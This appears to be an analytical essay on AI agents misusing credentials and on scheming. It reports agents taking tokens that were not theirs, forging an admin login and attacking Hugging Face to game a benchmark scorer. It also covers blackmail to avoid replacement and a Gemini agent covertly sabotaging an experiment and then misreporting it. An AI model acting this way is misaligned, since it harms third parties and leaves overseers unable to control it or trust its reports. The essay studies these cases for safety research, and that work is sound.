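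The latest edition, from August 2026, replaces the heading "Sabotage" with "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". It covers the models that Anthropic had on July 15, in particular Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an outside explanation of the 186-page report, lists the eight pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic considers:

- deliberately weak effort on safety research across many tasks, known as sandbagging
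- active sabotage of particular safety research
- backdoors in code that would help future misaligned models
- corrupted training data for future models
- self-exfiltration followed by independent operation
- a persistent rogue deployment inside Anthropic
- sabotage of research at other large AI developers
- interference with decisions in major governments

Self-exfiltration requires a route to the model's weights, while inserting backdoors or corrupting data requires the ability to change code or data. Sandbagging requires no extra access, since the agent only has to do its assigned work badly.

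Anthropic's calculation resembles the five-part chain, but it starts with the model's motives. It separates misalignment already observed from two unknown kinds, one that would appear across a wide range of situations and one that would appear only in certain contexts. For each kind, it multiplies three quantities, which rest on claims about whether the misalignment exists, how much harm it would lead to, and whether Anthropic would prevent that harm. For harmful tendencies that appear only in certain contexts, part of the argument is that a model would have to get more things right than current models are capable of.

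Anthropic argues in the report that a model would probably need several attempts to cause serious but reversible harm, that many of these would occur where the company monitors its agents, and that the company would probably detect at least one and act. If, for illustration, each attempt had an independent 30% chance of being detected, the company would detect at least one of ten attempts about 97% of the time. The chance would be much lower if the same gap in monitoring could hide all ten.

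This argument works less well for irreversible harm. If an agent changes a dataset in ten places, a company that discovers one change can search for the others, but discovering a week later that the agent copied the weights does not bring them back. Anthropic addresses irreversible threats separately. It expects them to arise mainly through self-exfiltration or a rogue internal deployment, and argues that it would probably stop them before they caused catastrophic harm.

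Most of the report depends on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the company's oversight. The lack of evidence of secret sabotage is a good reason to think there has been little of it if this claim is true, but a much weaker reason if it is false. Anthropic lists the possibility that the claim is false first among the report's limitations. The outside explanation calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy", though its author is glad Anthropic tried to formalise them.

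METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. METR had much more access in November for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). There, it agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

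Anthropic still considers catastrophic harm less likely through customers' use of its models than through its own, partly because it expects customers to use them less and more cautiously. That is reasonable for Anthropic's own weights and research, but less certain for other AI developers and governments, because Anthropic doesn't control what access they grant. Even on a company's own machines, access can be wider than the company intends, as in the accident where sub-agents with access to sensitive resources skipped permission checks.

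Neither the company nor an outside assessor can be sure which of these permissions an agent has noticed, so it is usually safer to assume it knows about all of them. With the invented numbers, that assumption overstates the agent's own estimate only modestly, at 0.15 instead of 0.09. An assessor who assumes the agent doesn't know about a permission may rule out its use, and the agent may then discover it during a run.

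## What have agents done with credentials they found?

Agents have found access that nobody meant them to use, both during office work and in tests, and some have used it. The known cases from 2026 range from one borrowed GitHub token to an intrusion by about 700 agents.

### Borrowed tokens at Anthropic

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its staff used unfinished versions of the model for everyday work and reported anything surprising. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with the model includes two of these reports about credentials.

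In one case, a user asked the model to make a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched for another way to do the job, found a personal access token that someone had misplaced on an internal system, and used it. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token belonged to a different user, so it had good reason to think it wasn't authorised to use it.

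In the other, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do so. It found a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, on the computer where it was running, and used it to post a message from its user's account to a question-answering bot in a public channel. The model had broad permissions on that computer by design, so it may not have had to bypass any control to read the token. But permission to read files on a computer doesn't include permission to write to colleagues in the user's name.

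Each time, the model lacked a login or tool it needed for its task, and the token provided it. Anthropic doesn't describe the model exploring what else either token could reach.

In a third report, the model used an internal tool in a clearly unsupported way, which required setting an environment variable whose name included `DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED`. Most variable names give little information about authorization, but this one contained an explicit warning against other uses.

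Anthropic also looked for unreported incidents by running a monitor, built on the older Claude Opus 4.5, over about 10% of the model's actions during internal coding work. The monitor found "occasional incidents" of the same kind, including aggressively acquiring tokens and using overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed. It found nothing more concerning in the model's actions or reasoning. Anthropic doesn't give the number of incidents or actions, so readers can't calculate a rate.

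Anthropic changed Claude Code to reduce the problem. It found that instructions in the prompt helped with some of it, but not when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data two months after the release also ran on Opus 4.6, in a different coding tool.

### Irregular's simulated company

Irregular, a security company that tests AI systems for OpenAI, Anthropic and others, published an experiment in March 2026 in which agents worked inside a simulated company called MegaCorp. The agents ran on models from Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic.

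In one test, agents were assigned to write LinkedIn posts from material in a company's database. They got around conventional security systems and published sensitive password information without being asked, according to the Irish Examiner's *Exploit every vulnerability*. The agents disclosed the credentials instead of using them, which could do just as much damage because anyone who read the posts could try the passwords.

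In another test, the system refused an agent access to a shareholders' report. AI Productivity reports that a sub-agent working under it then found a secret key in the database's source code and used it to forge an administrator's session. The sub-agent had apparently worked out what the system used the key for. The key let it pose as someone with much wider permissions, whereas a password would only have let it log in as the password's owner.

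The instructions make these results harder to interpret. According to Briefly's *Exploit every vulnerability*, the senior agent was told to be a strong manager and to instruct its two sub-agents to "creatively work around any obstacles". Nobody told any of the agents to bypass security controls or use cyberattack tactics. A human assistant with the same instructions would probably not forge a login, but a refused request is an obstacle in the ordinary sense. The experiment is therefore better evidence about agents under pressure to get results than about agents with neutral instructions. In Anthropic's GitHub case, by contrast, the employee had only asked for a pull request, as far as the company's account shows.

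Irregular also built the company and chose what the agents could find there. Irregular sells security testing, so it benefits when such results attract attention. The experiment shows that agents built on commercial models can take these steps without explicit instructions to attack anything, but it can't show how often they would in a real office.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The largest known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. The benchmark gives each agent software with a specified weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

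OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, conducted a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

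Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which OpenAI had not intended. They looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed that they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a shared store from which they installed software. About 1,200 agents came to use it as a message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

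OpenAI's agents had built a similar board in May using only a login that OpenAI had given them for installing software. The login also let them write to the store, so they did not need to exploit a vulnerability. This unintended use of their own credential came two months before they used anyone else's in the attack.

#### Fourteen user tokens

On July 9, an agent found a dataset on Hugging Face that contained records of earlier runs on a similar benchmark. Only people the owner had approved could open it. The agent asked on the message board whether others had Hugging Face credentials. As at Anthropic, the agents started with a goal and then looked for a credential that would let them achieve it.

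The next morning, another agent found 14 user credentials in a public Hugging Face dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had write access and posted the credentials on the board. Wijk and colleagues describe what appears to be the same discovery but count only two working credentials. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing theirs, and neither report explains the difference.

The agent shared its test result, so the other agents could start with working credentials without repeating the search. Of the five conditions for success, the agent had established validity and part of the scope for everyone who read the board.

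The path was still missing. For the rest of the day, agents tried to open new accounts and requested access to private datasets. A few owners approved requests, others did not reply, and Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots. One agent chose which stolen token to use for its request by how established the token's account looked, because the dataset's owner was more likely to approve a request from an established account.

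#### A storage credential and its bucket

On July 11, agents found a weakness that exposed credentials from Hugging Face's own production systems. One agent recovered a pair of cloud storage credentials, then reported on the board that they were valid and identified the bucket they opened.

From these two facts, the other agents learned much of what introspection would reveal about a token, but not whether the holder could delete the bucket's contents or what those contents were worth.

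The agents treated other credentials similarly. According to OpenAI's timeline, they confirmed a token for Hugging Face's messaging service and, a day later, a different type of token for the same service. The timeline also describes a private key for the company's code repositories as a high-value discovery that agents flagged for later use. A list of tested and labelled credentials let them plan further steps.

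#### A refusal and what lay beyond it

An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained temporary credentials that belonged to one of Hugging Face's production machines. The credentials let it read information about that machine and the group of programs it was running in, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets.

The word "production" alone might have led an observer to expect these credentials to give much wider access. The refusals were good evidence of what this identity could do, but not of what the agents could do together. Elsewhere in the same systems, another agent found a credential for an access-management tool. It used the credential to list about 54 destinations and obtained a read-only administrator's view of one group of machines.

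Some credentials also removed limits on others. Hugging Face had restricted network access to its code repositories, so a credential for the code alone would not have been enough from outside. The agents also obtained credentials for the company's private network, which gave them a way to reach the repositories.

By July 13, agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, along with limited internal data. This was exfiltration, although the material belonged to another company and did not include the agents' own weights. There was less sabotage: agents changed one private code repository and proposed merging the change, but it never became part of the company's software.

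#### How news of access spread

Hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours, and the timing suggests that they joined because they learned access was possible. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed, early on July 11, that it could read files from a Hugging Face server.

The threshold rule would predict this. The confirmation raised the apparent chance of success for agents that already wanted what Hugging Face might have, and more of them found an attempt worthwhile. Other explanations also fit. Some agents were handing out assignments, new agents were arriving in large numbers, and many tended to help with whatever the others were doing. There was no comparison group of agents without the news, so the effects can't be measured separately.

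Early on July 12, many agents stopped running for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. One agent correctly concluded that its token was invalid and told the board. Another, which had also lost access, received an error that normally means a service is unavailable. It guessed that too much activity had overloaded the service and decided to wait.

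#### Agents that held back

A few agents recognised what a credential would let them do and decided against some or all of it. One had a key for a cloud management service and noted that it could restart or delete machines Hugging Face was using. It decided not to because of what it called huge ethical risks. It was right that deleting machines was outside its task, but so was everything else it was doing there. It kept using stolen Hugging Face credentials.

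Another agent realised that a system the agents had broken into contained credentials for sending email. It considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, then asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent complied.

Consulting the board could also make agents less restrained. Some treated the lack of a prohibition there as permission to use credentials, even though the board had no authority over the credentials. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that the board had not prohibited using them outside Hugging Face, and took this as freedom to check what the credentials could access.

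None of the agents told a person what was happening. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. One thought about reporting exposed credentials but decided that this was not its task. Another recognised signs of a serious breach and decided not to use the secrets, but saw no user it could notify.

#### Inside OpenAI

Agents also reached OpenAI's own infrastructure. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the software store. They had not taken part in the original theft, but they used the key material to regain administrator access to the store.

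Agents then obtained cloud credentials and read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored them, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Those credentials could have been especially useful to an agent that wanted to avoid detection, but OpenAI does not report that the agents used them this way. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

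The timing of the incident helps in judging how likely an agent is to finish before anyone stops it. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests at 12:03 UTC. The timeline lists the theft of the secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. On June 27, responders had already linked suspicious network activity to the same benchmark, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

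Credentials also helped OpenAI understand what had happened. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion without knowing who was responsible. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When the responders contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same events.

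### Tests that reached other companies

Google has confirmed that its Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test in May 2026. In two cases, Gemini reportedly used working credentials from public code. If so, it relied on accidentally published credentials that still worked, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

In a similar case, Irregular and Anthropic together identified a test that had reached a real company with no connection to it. *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* (Freestone, 2026) describes how a naming mistake sent models beyond their intended targets. In a handful of runs, a model exploited real vulnerabilities, extracted credentials and gained access to a live production database.

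The naming error makes this case different from the attack on Hugging Face. If testers tell a model to break into a target but point it at the wrong one, the model may be doing what it believes they want. The credentials it extracts might show that the system is real, for instance by including the names of actual customers or services, but only if the model considers that possibility, and a well-made test can contain convincing names too.

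### What the agents at OpenAI wanted

Wijk and colleagues had access to the reasoning the agents wrote before acting, which is unavailable for most incidents. This is better evidence of motive than the explanation PocketOS's agent gave after the deletion, although written reasoning can still be incomplete.

The investigators had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. One agent could have several reasons.

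| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| A broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent had to attack | 25 |
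| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60% of the agents were mainly after the scorer, the program that decided whether an agent had passed, while around 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other runs. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions and describes the behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its developers did not intend. The two accounts are compatible, since both describe agents trying to pass a test by cheating.

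The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting the specified weakness. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and mistakenly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. That belief led to their interest in the scorer, and much of the intrusion was an attempt to learn about the check. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

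Some agents were also wrong about what access to Hugging Face would give them. They thought the company might host part of the scorer or the software they had to attack. One of the most active coordinators assigned other agents to look for a connection, and they found none. An assessor who considered only what Hugging Face actually held would have underestimated the agents' interest in it.

OpenAI's analysis supports the view that difficult tasks drove the behaviour. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. During training, the research model had sometimes earned rewards after probing systems outside its task, and this probing became more common as training went on.

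The agents' instructions specified which weakness to use, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another justified carrying on with "task impossible, peers doing it". Stating more clearly what the agents were authorized to do might have helped in some cases, but most of the agents that recognised the limit ignored it.

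These findings call for caution for several reasons. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not have time to inspect the table's classifications in detail. They scanned only 10 to 30 transcripts to assess whether agents knew they were doing something unintended.

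The investigation's scope ended on July 13, so it did not cover the later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators could not run the research model themselves, and they did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it.

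### Task-driven overreach and scheming

An agent overreaches when it exceeds its authorization in order to finish its task or appear to have finished it. Scheming differs from overreach in its goal and its concealment, so an agent could use the same stolen token for either.

The two token cases at Anthropic are overreach. The model was trying to make the pull request its user had asked for and to find information it needed for its work. It posted its Slack message in a public channel, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide what it was doing. The sub-agent that forged a login at Irregular's simulated company was also trying to get a report its team wanted.

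The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. The agents were trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them, and they stated their intentions openly in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but showed only rare, weak signs of intending to deceive people. The clearest of these signs involved Hugging Face, where agents wrote innocent-sounding descriptions of harmful changes. Nothing in the findings suggests that the agents had a long-term plan to gain power or escape OpenAI's control.

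OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit particular weaknesses, but the agents pursued a passing score whether or not they could, which their developers did not intend. Many of the agents also planned to make the scorer believe they had followed the rules. If scheming includes deceiving an automated scorer to get a high score, some of these agents were scheming.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. Two thirds of the agents in the table were interested more broadly in infrastructure or credentials, which could be useful for almost any later purpose. This resembles the general pursuit of resources that people worry about in a scheming AI, although here the resources served a group of agents trying to cheat on the same test.

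The agents' behaviour is probably best described as severe overreach with some features of scheming. Calling it overreach doesn't make it less serious, since Hugging Face lost the same data whatever the agents' reasons were, but it does affect predictions about when agents will misuse credentials. An agent that overreaches is most likely to misuse one when something blocks its work, so its developer can look for the problem by giving it difficult or impossible tasks. A scheming agent might wait for a better chance, so good behaviour on difficult tasks would be weaker evidence that it was safe.

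### Why the incidents give no base rate

Calculating the base rate of misuse requires knowing how many agents came across a credential and how many of them misused it. The published incidents include some of the misuse cases but provide almost no data on how many agents came across a credential.

Even the attack on Hugging Face, with its thousands of pages of records, does not provide a usable rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, but the exact number is not public. If it was 20,000, the roughly 700 attackers were 3.5% of the total, and if it was 90,000, they were 0.8%. Among agents that had been on the message board for several hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. These percentages measure different things. The agents also influenced one another, so it would be wrong to treat their actions as 700 independent decisions. If the first few agents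 had not found the board, there might have been no attack.

The setting was also unusual, because the agents were there to hack, some of their safeguards were off, and many of their tasks were impossible. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the software and instructions that its customers use. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring those customers, and a hundredfold reduction could still leave many incidents among a very large number of agents. But a rate from the July experiments would be a poor guide to the behavior of an agent that fixes bugs for a shop.

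Public reports can overstate or understate how often agents misuse credentials they find. Dramatic incidents get reported, but people rarely write about an agent that reads an environment file and ignores the passwords in it. Misuse can also go unnoticed. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and a smaller company might never have traced such an attack to its source. Tests with planted secrets avoid some of these problems because researchers know how many agents had the opportunity to misuse them.

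## Does scheming depend on this information being in view?

An agent could have a hidden goal before it sees any credentials, even though it can't use them until it does. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks what must be true of a model before it would scheme. He defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems, which is a special case of covertly pursuing unintended goals. For a model somewhat above human level that plans and understands its situation, he put the chance of scheming under standard training methods at about 25%, though he calls this a gut estimate.

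### What a schemer has to know

Carlsmith assumes that the model makes plans and carries them out. He then lists three prerequisites for scheming:

1. Situational awareness: the model understands that it is a model in training, what the training rewards, and how the world works in general.
2. Beyond-episode goals: the model cares about what happens after the episode, which is roughly the period whose consequences training directly rewards or punishes.
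3. A power-motivated strategy: the model believes that performing well in training will help it, or other AI systems, gain power that serves those goals.

Carlsmith divides situational awareness into general information about the world, such as how machine learning works, and self-locating information, such as which model this is, which company is training it and when. Training text contains plenty of general information. He is less sure about self-locating information, because a model that outputs "I am GPT-4" may only have learned the expected reply. But if a model uses such a claim coherently, he thinks people should assume by default that it understands the claim.

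Training can teach a model that it is an AI and that companies run such models as agents, but the model usually has to learn from its context what a particular deployment can reach and who is watching it.

Carlsmith doubts that a model needs much self-locating information to start scheming. Even without knowing who it is or what year it is, it could decide that it will do better by performing well now and getting more power and information later. He also expects useful assistants to learn a lot about their situation, because managing a person's email and appointments requires it. He thought coding might require less of this knowledge. That exception probably covers little coding work in 2026, because agents routinely read configuration files, logs and messages.

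There are three main views of what happens if developers keep the local facts out of an agent's context:

- The planning view is that the agent can't form a workable plan without them, so withholding them delays scheming.
- The search view is that an agent with tools can look for the facts, so withholding them gains little.
- The patience view is that a schemer needs only to expect that access will come, so its present leverage affects when it acts but not whether it schemes.

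### Planning without local facts

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) provides some evidence for the planning view, although it is about accidents, not scheming. The researchers gave small open-weight models accounts with limited permissions on the databases of a simulated shop, and planted an administrator's credential among the application's settings. In a task written to test whether agents would use the credential, a user asked them to remove some unused data that their own accounts could not delete. No agent found the credential in 288 trials. In 127 of them, agents guessed at administrator accounts instead, and the databases refused every guess. These agents had a rough plan but lacked the credential they needed to carry it out.

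Agents did better on other tasks. Across all 4,032 trials with limited permissions, they saw the credential in 106 and used it in 24 of those (about 23%). They mostly used it to try to change the structure of the data, which their own accounts didn't allow. Kaya and colleagues made this count after seeing their results, and all the uses came from two models, so the 23% is only a rough guide. The models were also far smaller than the ones companies use for serious agent work.

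*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) studied scheming directly in 400 simulated scenarios, each with a harmless task that the agent could complete without scheming. The scenarios varied in four ways: whether the agent had an explicit long-term goal, whether it was under pressure (such as a threat of replacement), how detailed its hints about pursuing the goal were, and which parts of its work someone monitored.

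The long-term goal had the strongest effect on whether the five agents schemed. Hints mainly helped agents go from scheming in their reasoning to acting covertly. Qwen models schemed in nearly every run with light hints, while OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed ones to reach similar rates. This fits a modest version of the planning view, in which a motive leads to action more often once the agent can see how to act on it.

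A hint in *SchemeArena* both informs and encourages the agent, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of information. Some agents schemed without a long-term goal, pressure or hints, but they still had the scenario's files and tools. Ruan and colleagues therefore never tested an agent that knew nothing about its access. They also kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it during selection, which makes the rates too high to apply to agents in general.

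Both studies suggest that missing facts can stop particular acts. Neither shows that an agent without those facts has no hidden goal.

### Agents that look for the facts

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that supports the search view. Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The agent started with a simple prompt and a short log, then learned from workplace messages that it had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, that the project's leader had restricted its permission to post, and that the experiment would run that night.

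The agent reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it should "intervene subtly". It inspected the training code, found a missing check and exploited the gap so that the run would finish normally without making the intended change. In its summary the next morning, the agent reported a success. It admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions about the run.

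Nobody had told the agent about the missing check, so it discovered an important part of its leverage on its own. But the researchers had prepared the messages and code for it to find, and its instructions described it as the team's de facto technical lead. Outside simulations, OpenAI's agents and Google's Gemini have also found working credentials for other companies' systems.

The failed searches in Kaya and colleagues' study show the limits of this view. Their agents had at most 15 turns, and those in the purpose-built task never looked in the right place. Suppose each step of a search has a 2% chance of revealing the missing fact. An agent would find it about 26% of the time in 15 steps and about 98% of the time in 200. Leaving a fact out of the prompt might therefore keep an agent from learning it in a short run but rarely in a long one. If the fact isn't anywhere the agent can look,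 more steps don't help. A search also leaves records that may alert the people in charge before it succeeds.

### Waiting for access

Carlsmith explains why a model might scheme with no leverage. In one of his examples, OpenAI is training GPT-6. GPT-6 will never escape the company's control, but GPT-8 will be able to two years later. GPT-6 might still behave well in order to help GPT-8. This makes sense only if GPT-6 can influence its successors' goals, or if GPT-8 will have similar goals anyway.

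The choice rule for a single attempt can also cover waiting. Suppose an agent values success at 100 and failure at 0, and has a 0.15 chance of success now. It also thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it will get wider access later, which would give it a 0.6 chance of success. If it can make only one attempt and loses nothing by waiting, acting now has an expected value of 15 and waiting has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.6 × 100 = 18, so it waits. If a newly found credential raises its present chance to 0.25, acting now has an expected value of 25, so it acts now instead of later, as expected on the patience view.

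Waiting is not always worthwhile, however. Carlsmith describes a model that cares about getting gold coins over the next six months but can't escape for at least a year, so it has no reason to scheme with that escape in mind. A model that wants as many paperclips as possible might accept a tiny chance of controlling the world's resources, whereas one that mainly wants to make a single paperclip might as well make it now.

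Expected leverage also affects whether a model schemes at all, not just when it acts. Carlsmith compares this to how a prison's security affects whether inmates bother to plan an escape. If a model expected that neither it nor any successor would ever get far, it would have much less reason to scheme. So a schemer doesn't need leverage now, as the patience view holds, but it probably needs to expect some in the future. A model could form that expectation from public documents about how companies use agents, so hiding one company's credentials would do little to change it.

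There is hardly any direct evidence for or against this view, because a patient schemer and an honest agent behave alike until an opportunity comes. *SchemeArena* found a strong effect of long-term goals, which fits this view, but its instructions gave the agents those goals. The result therefore shows how agents behave once they have such a goal, but it doesn't show how often training produces one.

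### Tests that put access into the environment

Early tests of scheming mainly measured ability. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used 14 tasks to test whether GPT-4o could model itself and others. In some, the model had to notice that it couldn't solve a problem without modifying itself, and then make the change. GPT-4o lacked strong abilities in these agent tasks, and Apollo thought it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

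In December 2024, Apollo published tests of "in-context scheming", in which the text a model read during the run gave it a reason to scheme. Models received a goal and then came across documents while they worked. In some tests, a model learned from these that its developers planned to replace it or were monitoring it, and it had the access to act on this. OpenAI's system card for o1 reported that the model tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time in one test, and tried to copy what it took to be its own weights 2% of the time in another.

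Ruan and colleagues take three preconditions for scheming from Apollo's paper. An agent must pursue goals consistently, recognise how people are monitoring it and find ways around that monitoring, and see scheming as a useful strategy. How an agent is monitored is a local fact, so this version of situational awareness requires more local knowledge than Carlsmith's.

Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment study used a similar approach with 16 models. In its best-known scenario, a model with access to a company's email learned that the company was about to replace it and that the person responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a summary quoted by Willison, Anthropic wrote that models from every developer sometimes acted this way when it was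 the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

These tests show that models would take harmful actions when they could see both a motive and an opportunity. They can't show how much the information about access contributed, because the designers supplied it together with a goal, a threat and a means of acting. For example, a 96% blackmail rate doesn't show whether the model would have searched for a secret if the emails hadn't contained one. Ruan and colleagues make this criticism of earlier scheming tests in general.

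Recent models get much better results on the 2025 scenarios. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have perfect scores. However, the score for Haiku 4.5 is weak evidence. Anthropic did not publish the model's full results on a related set of tests because it often wrote that it suspected a test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Haiku 4.5 had also trained on similar scenarios.

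Kutasov and colleagues retrained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant with a strong goal declined an unethical way to achieve it. Its rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values. But this kind of training didn't reduce misbehaviour on a separate set of automated audits, so the model had partly learned how to behave in one type of test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on similar scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The good results of later Claude models are therefore more convincing than those of Haiku 4.5.

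Newer scenarios still produce covert behaviour, mostly in one model. When Lynch and colleagues ran the research simulation 20 times for each of 12 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never did so in their combined 200 runs, although many interfered openly and told the team. The researchers warn against ranking models by these rates because they had adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

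*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes the most realistic recent test. Lim and Neo took 100 recorded sessions between programmers and a coding agent, cut each one off partway through, and had another model play the user from there. The simulated user asks the agent to submit a code change. The agent's own credential fails, but a nearby file contains a colleague's working one.

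Lim and Neo ran three current models on each session, and each model misused the colleague's credential in one to six of its 100 runs. They classify this as overeagerness, their term for overreach, rather than scheming. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that switching accounts might be risky, then switched anyway.

### Why planted credentials are hard to interpret

An agent that leaves a planted credential alone may be respecting the limits of its authorization, but it may also have missed the credential, failed to understand what the credential opens, or decided to wait. Lim and Neo found that in several runs the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's credential. Their rates of 1% to 6% are therefore shares of all runs, including those in which the agent had no real opportunity.

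An agent might also suspect that a key is a trap. Suppose it starts with a 10% estimate that it is being tested. If a powerful key turns up just after a refusal in 60% of tests but only 5% of ordinary sessions, finding one should raise the estimate to 57%. If the figure for ordinary sessions were 30%, the estimate would rise only to 18%. Secrets are common in company code, so a key should arouse little suspicion by itself, but more if it turns up exactly when the agent needs it.

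Makers of decoy secrets have a similar problem. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating these decoys, criticises earlier systems for producing them in a fixed way that doesn't adapt to the organisation. A key in a shop's configuration file might be recognisable as a decoy if it is for a system the shop doesn't otherwise use.

There is good evidence that models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier, to look for this distinction in the internal activity of six open-weight models. In every model, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer, meaning that it would correctly rank a test prompt against a deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability grew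 with size across 15 models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The cues that models use to recognize a test may change as models grow. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models responded to the format of a prompt, while larger ones often reasoned about the situation. Their models were all small by current standards, but if the pattern continues, fooling a leading model will require a plausible reason for the key to be there as well as a realistic file format.

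It is less clear that suspicion changes what a model does. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in under 7% of those where it said it was in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such drop in the research simulation. It voiced suspicion in 12 of 20 runs and covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those, compared with four of the other eight. These samples are too small to show whether suspicion made a difference, but they do show that a model can suspect a test and misbehave anyway, perhaps because it treats the situation as a game or a story. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude did something like this in the 2025 scenarios, taking the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and behaving as it expected a fictional AI would.

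A planted credential can inflate the misuse seen in a test as well as reduce it. An agent that thinks it is in a puzzle might infer that the designer meant it to use the credential.

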